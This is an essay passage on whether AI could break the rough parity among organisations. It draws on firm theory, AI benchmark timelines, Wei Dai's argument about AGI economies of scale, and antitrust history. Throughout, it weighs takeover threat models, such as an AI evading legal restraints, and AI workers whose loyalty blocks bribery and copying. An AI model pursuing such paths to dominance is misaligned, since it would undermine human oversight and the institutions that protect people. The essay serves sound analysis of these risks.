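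The equality of minds can't explain rough parity by itself, but it may explain why losses of parity are often temporary. When two groups have similar minds, the stronger one's advantages are things like weapons, money, schools and administrative methods, all of which the weaker one can understand. Given time and resources, it can learn to make the weapons and run the schools. A group under close control may have neither, since its masters can forbid it to read or meet. Small forces have also sometimes conquered much larger societies before they could learn to resist.

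This suggests a more modest version of the parity explanation, in which similar minds let organisations copy most of each other's advantages but do not keep the organisations equal. An AI system could break that pattern even if it started with few resources, because its opponents might be unable to understand its methods however long they studied them.

Grace argues, however, that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is too little to let them dominate others. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Among animals, elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. If ability matters so little, small differences in it cannot decide which organisations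 dominate, and perhaps large ones cannot either.

A commenter on her essay objected that studies of IQ and income usually stop at about 130, while most of the very highest earners may be above that level. A bigger problem is that these people all live in societies with police, property law and elections, which exist partly to stop able people from taking what they want. The comparison shows how much intelligence is worth to someone subject to those restraints, so it is much weaker evidence about an actor that could evade them. The gnat example is not very reassuring either, because elephants have nothing to gain from ruling gnats, and people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction without particularly meaning to.

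Grace anticipates the reply that humans are too similar for such comparisons to be informative, and she answers it with chess ratings, which show that people can differ enormously at a skill. The chess example also shows how little a skill may be worth outside its own field, since a world champion who could beat a beginner in practically every game would still have no authority over the beginner's house.

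### How fast AI has crossed the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human chess ratings between about 800, for a beginner, and 2,882, the highest on record. Computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. They took more than thirty years in Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the same group estimates about 38 years for draughts. In the video game StarCraft, AI took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level.

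Outside games the record is more mixed. AI Impacts (2020) reports that software for classifying images took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that software for diagnosing that eye disease started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, software took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beyond the best one. These intervals have different starting points, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that AI does not always cross the human range at the same speed.

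The faster a technology improves, the more a given lead in time is worth. Chess computers gained about 42 Elo points a year on average as they rose from 800 to 2,882. At that pace, a program two years ahead of a rival would be about 85 points stronger and could expect to score 62% against it. If computers had covered the same range in three years, a two-year lead would have been worth almost 1,400 points, or odds of about 3,000 to one. Rivals who need two years to copy an advance would therefore remain serious opponents at the slower pace but would be almost irrelevant at the faster one.

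These timings end by 2020, and most of them describe programs that could do only one thing. Today's leading AI systems are general-purpose models built by very different methods from those earlier programs, so the fact that chess took decades does not mean a new skill will take them decades. AI Impacts similarly cautions that its figures would be less informative if progress came from AI systems improving themselves.

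### What test scores leave out about power

An AI that beats people on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, may not be able to beat them in a struggle for control, partly because the tasks cover only some of the necessary skills. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. AI is likely to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and it may make surprising errors even where it excels. A system that designed excellent weapons but was easily tricked by its suppliers would have trouble taking over anything, though it might still be dangerous in other ways, and people could supply the skills it lacked.

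The importance of an AI scoring above the best human also depends on whether people can combine their efforts. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve problems at level nine but nobody can solve one at level ten. Human society as a whole can't solve a level-ten problem either, so the first AI to do so surpasses all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. On the Manhattan Project, by contrast, an AI slightly better than the best physicist would have contributed only about as much as one more excellent physicist.

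Some contests have a ceiling beyond which more intelligence does not help. In 2007 researchers worked out how to play draughts perfectly, and two perfect players will always draw, even if one is vastly more intelligent. Two attentive children can reach the same point in noughts and crosses. If the contests that decide who holds power had a low ceiling, a much cleverer AI would gain little from its extra intelligence. Grace guesses that there is usually a lot of room above human performance but does not regard the matter as settled. She also points out that improvements on competing sides can cancel out, as when incredible virtual prosecutors face equally incredible virtual defence lawyers.

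Finally, researchers often compare an AI with people who have no AI, but its real opponents could use some. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target for this reason. An AI that makes art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image-generating software. She thinks an independent AI's advantage over a person with a similar tool might be small for big, slow decisions and larger where events move quickly. A government that could use AI systems as good as the one it was trying to restrain would be far stronger than one would predict from its officials' test scores alone.

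## Is it rivals or internal weakness that stops organisations from growing without limit?

Suppose a chain of cafés keeps opening branches. According to the parity explanation, competitors will eventually stop it, but many economists have looked inside the chain for what limits its growth. Head office may lose track of what is happening in ten thousand cafés, and local managers may stop trying. If such problems grow quickly enough with size, no organisation could take over the world even if nobody opposed it.

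### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) first asked why firms exist. A restaurant could hire a different person every hour, but someone would have to find out the going rate and negotiate each job. It is cheaper to sign one contract with a cook who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But if organising work inside a firm saves money, why doesn't one big firm produce everything?

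Coase suggested that each extra transaction may cost more to organise as a firm grows, and that the owner may start putting people and materials to the wrong uses. The firm may also have to pay more for what it needs, for example because some people prefer to work in small businesses. It therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected firms to reach this limit sooner when their work was spread over a wide area, varied a lot, or depended on prices that often changed.

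A firm can reach a limit to its growth even without competitors. Suppose each worker brings a firm $100,000 a year after wages, but every pair of workers costs it $20 a year in meetings, misunderstandings and quarrels. The 101st worker creates 100 new pairs, which cost only $2,000. The 5,001st creates 5,000 new pairs, which cost $100,000 and cancel out everything that worker brings in. If the firm cut the cost per pair by 90%, it could grow to about 50,000 workers before it hit the same problem. Real firms avoid most of these pairings by having people report to managers, but then the managers have to absorb the reports, and people take in information and make decisions slowly.

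### Why a large firm can't imitate small ones

In *The limits of firms* (2009), a reprinted chapter, the economist Oliver Williamson recast Coase's question by asking why a large firm can't do everything a group of small firms can do, and more. A carmaker that bought its seat supplier could let the supplier's managers carry on exactly as before and step in only when this would clearly help, perhaps by having the two businesses share a car park. Economists call this *selective intervention*. The merged firm would never do worse than the two separate firms, and it would sometimes do better. Williamson argued that if selective intervention were possible, a single firm would organise all economic activity (Foss, 2006, *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*).

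Williamson answered that owners can't convincingly promise to leave their managers alone. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) describes Michael Riordan's version of this argument, in which the buyer gains control of the other firm's accounts. Suppose the carmaker promises the head of the seat division a tenth of any money she saves. She saves $1 million, so it owes her $100,000. But the carmaker can charge more of its general overheads to her division until the savings look like $200,000, and pay her only $20,000. She can't rely on a court to enforce the original promise, because the dispute is inside one firm. If she expects this to happen, she won't work as hard as she would have in her own company.

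*More on Selective Intervention* describes Oticon, a maker of hearing aids that experimented with a very flat, decentralised organisation. The company found the arrangement hard to sustain, partly because managers who give their staff freedom can usually take it back, and the staff know that.

Williamson's theory depends on two assumptions about people, which he set out in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). They can think through only so much, which he called *bounded rationality*, and they will sometimes cheat for their own benefit, which he called *opportunism*. He admitted that this was a "stark and rather jaundiced" view of human nature. If everyone in an organisation wanted the same thing, the seat division's manager would not need a bonus and head office would have no reason to fiddle the accounts.

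Shared aims would not solve the problem in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), however. Hayek was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but his point also applies to a head office. A lot of useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half empty or a machine standing idle. Central planners need statistics, and compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter for a decision. So Hayek thought the person on the spot should decide. Prices then do much of the coordinating. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without having to know what caused the shortage.

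A firm that owned everything would have no outside market to give it prices for things like machines and factories. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers this kind of explanation for the limits of firms. He takes it from Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners without real markets for such things could not work out how best to use them.

The internal-limits explanation therefore applies even to firms full of clever people. Such firms still have trouble motivating their staff and, even when everyone is loyal, getting employees' knowledge to whoever makes the decisions.

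### Testing the two explanations on sheltered firms

Organisations sheltered from rivals should expand and improve if rivals are the main constraint on them, but stagnate if internal limits matter more. Governments have run rough tests of this many times by protecting firms with tariffs, licences and legal monopolies.

Where competition is weak, the result looks more like stagnation than unlimited growth. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015) cites work by Krueger and Tuncer on Turkey in the 1960s, where industries without tariff protection did better on productivity than protected ones. A much broader study by Buccirossi and colleagues, summarised in the International Competition Network's *Economic Growth and Productivity* (2018), covered 22 industries in twelve rich countries from 1995 to 2005. It found that competition policy had a positive and statistically significant effect on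 the growth of *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. The OECD's *Factsheet on how competition policy affects macro-economic outcomes* (2014) likewise concludes that productivity grows faster in industries with more competition, but warns that the effect of competition law on a whole economy is hard to measure directly.

Management quality seems to follow the same pattern. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored management practices at manufacturers in several countries and found bad management more common where competition was weak. This fits Hayek's description of keeping costs down in a competitive industry as a constant struggle that takes up much of a manager's energy. He thought an inefficient manager could easily waste the margin on which profits depend.

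The infant-industry argument is a respectable case for protecting industries from competition. A new industry has high costs at first but learns by producing, so a few years of protection may let it become competitive. But the argument supports only temporary protection for new industries, and it gives no reason to expect an established monopoly to keep improving.

Sheltered firms are an imperfect test of whether internal weakness limits growth, because governments may protect industries that are already weak. Protected firms also still face many opponents. A tariff keeps foreign competitors out of one country but gives the protected firm no power abroad, and a government that grants a monopoly can control its prices or forbid it to enter other businesses. A protected telephone company that never expands into banking may not be allowed to.

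The studies also compare industries with more and less competition, while the internal-limits explanation is about what happens to one organisation as it grows. The people running a village's only shop can become lazy even if the shop stays small. So the evidence supports the idea that organisations have internal weaknesses, but much less the idea that these weaknesses get worse with size.

It does count against a simple version of the parity explanation, in which rivals only hold an organisation back. Rivals also seem to make the organisation better, so removing them takes away both an obstacle and a source of discipline. An AI system that pursued its goal relentlessly might not need the discipline, but we can't learn whether that is true from the history of firms.

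### How both causes can operate

Coase's account already includes rivals. In his theory, a firm stops growing when someone else could do the next piece of work more cheaply. Internal weakness raises the firm's costs, and those higher costs lose it business to competitors. If nobody else could do the work, the firm might keep growing despite being wasteful.

The combinations look roughly like this:

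| | Comparable rivals | No comparable rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination gets worse with size | Growth stops early | Growth slows, but a wasteful giant may survive |
| Coordination does not get worse with size | A few very large organisations hold one another in check | Neither cause stops growth |

Strong rivals or bad coordination might each be enough alone to limit an organisation's growth. So finding that firms have serious internal problems doesn't show that their rivals are unimportant. Nearly all the organisations we can observe belong in the top left of the table, which makes it very hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

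Internal limits may also be part of the reason organisations have rivals. Coase quotes the economist Frank Knight, who pointed out that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a powerful reason to expand without limit. Knight thought that something equally powerful must make firms less efficient as they grow, or there would be hardly any competition left. The parity explanation starts from the existence of rivals, but on Knight's view they exist partly because internal limits stop any one organisation from absorbing the others.

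If AI removed the internal limits, competing AI systems might therefore not stay separate for long.

### AI workers who share one goal

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019), a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, argues that the difficulty of coordinating people limits how large organisations grow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Size has advantages. A big firm spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and some products become more useful as more people use them. When two monopolies in different industries merge, they can also stop overcharging each other. But Dai argues that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size it cancels out these advantages.

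If every worker were an AI system that wanted what the chief executive wants, nobody would have to audit the staff or design bonuses for them. A division that knew its machines were worn out would say so, because it would gain nothing by hiding it. Dai thinks nearly all of the coordination costs that come from differences in values would disappear, so firms could grow much larger. Purely in terms of efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. He adds that some countries may notice this, put all their productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that refuse to.

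The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument "quite compelling", provided that people can build human-level AI that does what its overseer intends, but he raised several doubts in the comments. When he worked in large companies, his aims did not clash with theirs, but the company's plan was so large and complicated that he couldn't easily understand it. AI workers with identical goals might still need to spend a lot of effort sharing what they know.

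Dai replied, using an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, that a firm with loyal workers could let each division run like a separate company while a chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is the selective intervention that Williamson thought impossible for human firms, because managers could not trust head office to keep its promises. Divisions that shared head office's goals would not need any promises, so Dai's proposal addresses Williamson's explanation of why firms stay small.

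Shah pointed out that competition between separate companies lets us see which ones succeed, and that this information would still be lost with a single giant. Its divisions survive or fail together, and each may become the only organisation that does its kind of work, so nobody can tell whether it does the work well. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the giant could close those that lost money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest harm organisations more than other coordination problems do. Dai was still somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values could coordinate badly.

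Computer networks offer some evidence about coordination without conflicting interests. In the discussion under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, one commenter claimed that every network runs into diminishing returns as it grows, because its machines spend more and more effort communicating. Another replied that a well-designed system, such as the directory that translates internet names into addresses, can keep this overhead almost in proportion to its size. The total overhead then grows with *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of machines. Going from a thousand machines to a million would double the overhead per machine, compared with a thousandfold increase if every machine had to talk to every other. The first commenter answered that many problems do not divide so neatly, and that signals can't travel faster than light. A huge AI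 organisation therefore seems feasible for work that can be divided, but much more doubtful for other work.

AI workers also might not share one goal. *AGIs as collectives* describes a hypothetical group of AI systems that cooperate because it suits each of them, much as people do. Its members might want different things, and trainers might struggle to work out which of them deserved credit for a joint success. Such a group would have some of the same problems as a human firm.

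Shah also objected that countries have laws to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and he saw no strong reason to expect those laws to disappear. He was more worried about governments, since a state that put its economy under one AGI might no longer need to answer to its people. Dai thought that competition between countries would weaken these limits on companies, because a country that kept its firms small would fall behind. Shah doubted that countries compete in the way firms do, since an inefficient country does not usually vanish, but he agreed that military competition would create real pressure to centralise.

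On this point Shah seems right about companies for now, but Dai's argument is stronger for states, which no antitrust authority can restrain. Dai does mention a reason for caution. Many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, largely because of theory, and he recognises that he is also using theory to predict the future.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Dai's argument addresses conflicting interests much better than it addresses Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) address that problem in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* with a mathematical model of when central control is more efficient than local control.

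Imagine two cafés, each with its own manager, and a head office. Either head office owns both cafés, or each manager owns the one she runs. The managers and head office then decide how much effort to put in, such as whether a manager learns what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so how hard she tries depends on the share of the income she expects to get by bargaining afterwards.

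Two numbers describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from central coordination. It is the number of times more valuable extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together and not just one. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α (alpha) is how much a manager can achieve alone. It is the value of her extra effort when she runs her café by herself, as a fraction of its value when she runs it with head office. If α is 0, she can achieve nothing alone.

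The model divides the income using the *Shapley value*. The two managers and head office are treated as joining the business one at a time, in random order, and each receives the average of what they add on joining. Half the time, a manager joins before head office, so she adds only what she can do alone, which is nothing if she doesn't own her café. One time in six, she joins after head office but before the other manager. In the remaining third of cases she joins last, when it makes no difference who owns the cafés.

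Let her extra effort be worth 1 when she and head office run a single café. The parts of her reward that depend on ownership are then

head office owns both cafés: λ/6

each manager owns her own café: 1/6 + α/2

She tries harder under central ownership if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both sides by 6 gives

λ > 1 + 3α

If α = 0.2, λ has to be above 1.6, so coordination must raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. If she can achieve nothing without head office, any gain from coordination is enough. If she can do just as well without it, λ has to be above 4.

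The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Head office also tries harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be more efficient even if λ is somewhat lower than the condition requires.

The model represents Hayek's argument as knowledge that only the local manager can hold. If a café is useless without that knowledge, head office gains nothing by owning it, and local ownership is always more efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will change this by turning more local knowledge into data that anyone can copy. A shopkeeper may once have known better than a distant executive which customers love peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn a lot of this from its sales records. Once head office can get the knowledge, the condition on λ applies again.

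Head office also needs to be able to use what it receives. Suppose there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them at a time. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ has to be above about 6 if head office can handle 20 of them, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. An AI system that could follow every café at once would therefore make central ownership worthwhile in many businesses where it isn't today.

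The model makes the dispute more precise but does not settle it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for real firms. They also assume that the managers can't team up without head office, which makes the centre more valuable than it would otherwise be. And the model shows which kind of ownership is efficient within a business, but not how many businesses there will be, so a hundred centralised chains could still compete with one another.

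### Early evidence, and what still favours local control

Some firms moved decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across American private industry, the share of the top four firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Other studies they cite found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

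These figures fit the model, but mergers and cheap imports could have produced much of the same pattern. The figures also mainly cover older technology. In the one example where an AI system made the main decisions, Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop in 2025. The model made some very bad choices and didn't make a profit. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

History also has examples that point the other way. The economist Langlois notes that large firms such as Intel and Microsoft supply far fewer of their own inputs than the industrial giants before them did, and that IBM adapted by becoming more like its specialised competitors. This happened even though transport and communication were getting cheaper, which might have been expected to help central managers. Coase had already seen that the telephone makes it cheaper both to direct a distant branch and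 to buy from a distant supplier, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. AI could also lower both costs. If it can negotiate and check a contract in seconds, one of the main reasons for having large firms becomes weaker.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several other reasons decisions could stay local. Some knowledge may never make it into the data, especially about rare situations, where people can still do better than machines. Distance matters when decisions are urgent, so a rover on Mars has to make some choices without waiting for Earth. Even AI systems could not write contracts that covered every event, so it might help to let whoever is on the spot decide. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licensing can also block centralisation, and people may want a human judge or doctor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation overall, because they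 think the technical obstacles will shrink as AI improves.

The legal obstacles are different because they would remain even if machines were good at everything, as long as governments were strong enough to enforce the law and wanted to.

### If AI lifts the limit for everyone, or for only one

If AI removed most of the internal limits for every organisation at about the same time, none would gain an immediate advantage, and rough parity could survive. But organisations would have more reason to merge, and parity becomes more fragile as the number of rivals falls. Under the contest formula with m = 2, one of ten equal organisations would have about a 1% chance of beating the other nine if they combined against it. One of three would have a 20% chance against the other two combined, and one of two would have an even chance. Antitrust law could slow mergers between firms, but not between states.

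The outcome could be worse if only one organisation escaped its internal limits. In the example with costly pairs of workers, it would grow to 50,000 workers while its competitors were stuck at about 5,000. If strength is proportional to the number of workers, it would be ten times as strong as each of them, which was enough to beat three pooled rivals most of the time in the earlier contest example. It would not need to think better than its competitors, only to keep coordinating well at a size where they could not.

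Competitors would want to copy such an organisation, but they could not hire away its AI workers. Bostrom adds, in a passage quoted in the comments on Dai's essay, that they could not bribe those workers to become informants either. The loyalty that lets the organisation grow would also help it keep its secrets, so AI workers could weaken both an internal limit on growth and one of the main ways rivals catch up. This would matter much less if competitors could buy the same AI from the same supplier.

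## What stops a firm that outgrows its competitors?

A few firms have grown far beyond their competitors despite their internal weaknesses. Standard Oil refined about nine-tenths of America's oil in the late nineteenth century, and the East India Company ruled much of India. Competitors helped stop such firms from taking over the world, but so did courts and governments, which sometimes stepped in decades late. An AI developer that had left its competitors behind would have little besides courts and governments to restrain it.

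### How long firms last and how far they pull ahead

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. In every line of business, half of any group of companies typically disappeared within about ten years. Age hardly mattered, so a company that had traded for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had traded for five. If that rate never changed, about one company in a thousand would last a century.

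If you count only companies that both appeared and vanished during the period, their half-life is about seven years, which is too low because it leaves out the longest-lived companies. Including the companies that survived raises it to about twelve.

But a company can disappear without failing. Mergers and takeovers account for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcies and liquidations together for only 8%. When a large company buys a smaller competitor, the purchase counts as a death even though the buyer has grown. A single company could therefore take over an industry while the mortality figures stayed much the same, so high turnover is weaker evidence of effective competition than it seems.

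Most of these companies were never leaders either. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a later paper with a similar title, studies the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Of the hundred companies in the index when it began in 1984, 53 had gone by 2021. At that pace, half would be gone in about 34 years. Leading companies therefore seem to last much longer than ordinary ones, but few stay at the top for generations.

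Firms in the same business also differ a lot in productivity. The economist Chad Syverson has studied narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blade manufacturing. In a typical one, according to *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012), a plant that is more productive than 90% of the others gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant that is more productive than only 10%. Output per worker differs even more, by over four to one, partly because some plants have more machinery.

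These gaps tend to persist, which counts against the idea that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader does well. But a firm that is nearly twice as efficient as the stragglers still can't take over even a market as narrow as saw blades, because many other firms are almost as efficient.

The largest firms may be pulling further ahead of their competitors. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that sales in most American industries became more concentrated in a few large firms between 1982 and 2012. Concentration tended to rise more in industries where productivity and innovation were growing faster. They attribute this to customers moving more quickly to the best supplier, so that a modest advantage now wins a much larger share of the market. Other economists put more blame on weak antitrust enforcement. The newer concentration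 figures mentioned earlier are compatible with both explanations. Under either one, an industry can become more concentrated without a single firm dominating it.

### How much of Standard Oil's decline came before the court acted

Standard Oil is the most famous case of a firm that outgrew its competitors. John D. Rockefeller first gained control of Cleveland's refineries, and by 1878 he had about 90% of the nation's petroleum business, according to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil*. The federal government sued to dissolve the company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in May 1911. By then its share of refining had fallen below 70%, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*.

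Competitors' combined share of the market roughly tripled, from about 10% to over 30%, before the order to break up Standard Oil. Oil discoveries in Texas had brought Gulf and Texaco into the market, and Royal Dutch Shell entered after Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909. Demand was also shifting away from the kerosene for lamps that had made Standard Oil rich, and petrol outsold kerosene in 1910.

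The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, concludes that the Supreme Court decided the case wrongly. But Standard Oil's legal troubles began long before the 1911 ruling. It faced 33 separate complaints between 1880 and 1911, and Texas was among the states that sued it. Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*, recounts that Standard Oil turned down a chance to buy into the Texan discoveries because of how the state had treated Rockefeller. If so, Gulf got its opening partly because politicians were hostile to Standard Oil. We also can't know how harshly Standard Oil would have treated its new competitors if it hadn't faced a federal lawsuit.

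The break-up of Standard Oil did its owners no harm. It created 34 companies with the same shareholders, and Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to over $900 million by the end of 1913. ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* says the break-up did little to promote competition within the industry. One clear benefit was that it allowed a better refining process to be built at full scale. A chemist named William Burton had found a way to get more than twice as much petrol from a barrel of crude oil, but executives at headquarters thought it foolhardy to build his process at that scale. Standard Oil of Indiana did so once it was independent, and competitors later bought licences to use the process.

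Competition had therefore made Standard Oil much less dominant, but with more than three-fifths of the national market, it was still far larger than any competitor. Only the court stopped it from acting as a single company, 33 years after it had reached 90%.

### Do antitrust cases keep up with their markets?

AT&T, which ran most of America's telephones for much of the twentieth century, is probably the best example of the law doing what competitors could not. A new long-distance company needed to connect to people's homes, and AT&T owned most of the local wires. The government sued in 1974, AT&T agreed to a settlement in 1982, and it gave up its local companies in 1984. Its share of the long-distance market then fell from about 90% to around half in a dozen years. The case took almost a decade, but telephone networks were changing slowly enough for the remedy to matter when it came. (Several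 of the pieces later merged, and one of them bought AT&T itself in 2005.)

Microsoft's market changed faster than the courts could act. The US government sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of using its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape, which made a competing web browser. Six months later, Netscape agreed to sell itself to another company. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly. The final settlement in 2002 came too late to help Netscape and only restricted Microsoft's conduct. Microsoft eventually lost much of its importance because people moved to search engines and smartphones. Some observers think the lawsuit made Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, although nobody can prove it.

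In the first of two cases against Google, a judge ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally monopolised online search. In September 2025 he ordered it to help competing search engines with data and search results, but he did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that the remedies were still not ready more than a year later, and that the judge told a hearing he was increasingly concerned about the delays. Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. The government objects to Google being allowed to keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State officials want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones, as Dreid (2026) reported in *States Ask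 DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The second case concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had an illegal monopoly over parts of it. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange, where publishers pay a 20% fee to auction their space. In September 2026 Brinkema declined to order the sale. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google must instead open its auctions to competing tools and accept a compliance monitor, for six years rather than the fifteen the government requested. Google plans to appeal in this case too.

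*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, by journalist Karina Montoya (2026), gives an unflattering account of Judge Brinkema's reasoning. It reports that she thought breaking up the ad tech business would be too complex, complained that the government had not lined up a buyer, and gave weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt the market anyway. The judge in the search case had reasoned similarly about AI. If a court holds back because it expects competition to restrain the leading firm, and competition then fails to do so, nothing stops that firm. This is a particular worry with Google, since it is one of the leading AI companies.

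Advertisers and publishers also complain that the remedies against Google came too late. AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* notes that the ruling mainly covers the banner advertisements that dominated ten years ago, while much of the money has moved to video, audio and shopping sites. However, publishers may see some benefit sooner than they would have after a break-up, which would have meant years of appeals.

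In Meta's case, the market changed so much that the government lost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta had no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it. Meta's figures suggest how much its business has changed, with friends' posts making up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC is appealing, and the same appeals court will hear the Meta and Google search cases in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (November 2026).

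| Case | From lawsuit to remedy or ruling | Result | What happened to the market meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906–1911 | Break-up | Petrol overtook kerosene and new competitors grew |
| AT&T | 1974–1984 | Break-up | Long-distance competitors appeared, but local wires stayed with AT&T |
| Microsoft | 1998–2002 | Rules on conduct | Netscape sold itself within a year |
| Google search | 2020–2025, on appeal | Help for competitors, no sale of Chrome | AI chatbots became a new way to look things up |
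| Google advertising | 2023–2026, Google plans to appeal | Rules on conduct for six years | Much of the spending moved beyond banner advertisements |
| Meta | 2020–2025, on appeal | Meta won | TikTok became a major competitor |

Antitrust cases typically take four or five years even before the appeals finish. Standard Oil's dominance lasted much longer than that, but Netscape could not survive that long. AI companies release new models every few months, so a case that started when one developer first pulled ahead could easily end many generations of models later. Meta's victory may mean that competition had left the law nothing to fix, or that the FTC should have acted before Meta bought two promising competitors. I find neither reading easy to dismiss on the facts so far.

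### A company with an army

A government could have sent police into the offices of any of these companies. The East India Company is a harder case because it had its own soldiers. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after a secret deal with one of his commanders, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 troops, most of them Indian.

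The East India Company had serious opponents, but they failed to combine against it. In 1790 it allied with Hyderabad and the Marathas, two of the strongest powers in India, against a third, Mysore. It finally defeated Mysore in 1799 and was at war with the Marathas by 1803. This resembles the earlier example of a contest in which the leader fights its rivals one at a time and absorbs the strength of each one it beats.

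The British Parliament eventually brought the East India Company under control, which the Indian states had been unable to do. In 1772 the Company nearly ran out of money and asked the government for a loan, which gave ministers an opportunity to regulate it. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the directors show ministers their letters from India and set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the Company's political and military decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament later took away its trading monopolies. After a huge rebellion in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred its territory and army to the Crown.

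The East India Company could defeat kings in India, but it depended on a stronger state at home. Its army was months away by sea, so it was little use against Parliament. The directors and most shareholders lived in Britain, where they had to obey British courts. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter and the Royal Navy to protect its ships, and many of its officers hoped to retire to Britain with their savings.

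Parliament took until 1858, 101 years after the Battle of Plassey, to end the East India Company's rule in India, and the Company conquered most of the subcontinent in the meantime. The 1784 Act declared that schemes of conquest were against the nation's wishes, but this had little effect. Parliament was not neutral, since some of its members owned Company stock and others had made their fortunes in India. When the House of Commons passed a tougher bill in 1783, the king and the Company's supporters helped to defeat it in the Lords. After 1858 the British Crown ruled in the Company's place, so the people the Company had ruled were still not free.

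This case gives mixed support to the parity explanation. The firm overcame several opponents of roughly equal strength, which rivalry is supposed to prevent, and then gave way to a state it had never been able to fight.

### What governments can do to firms, and whether firms can capture them

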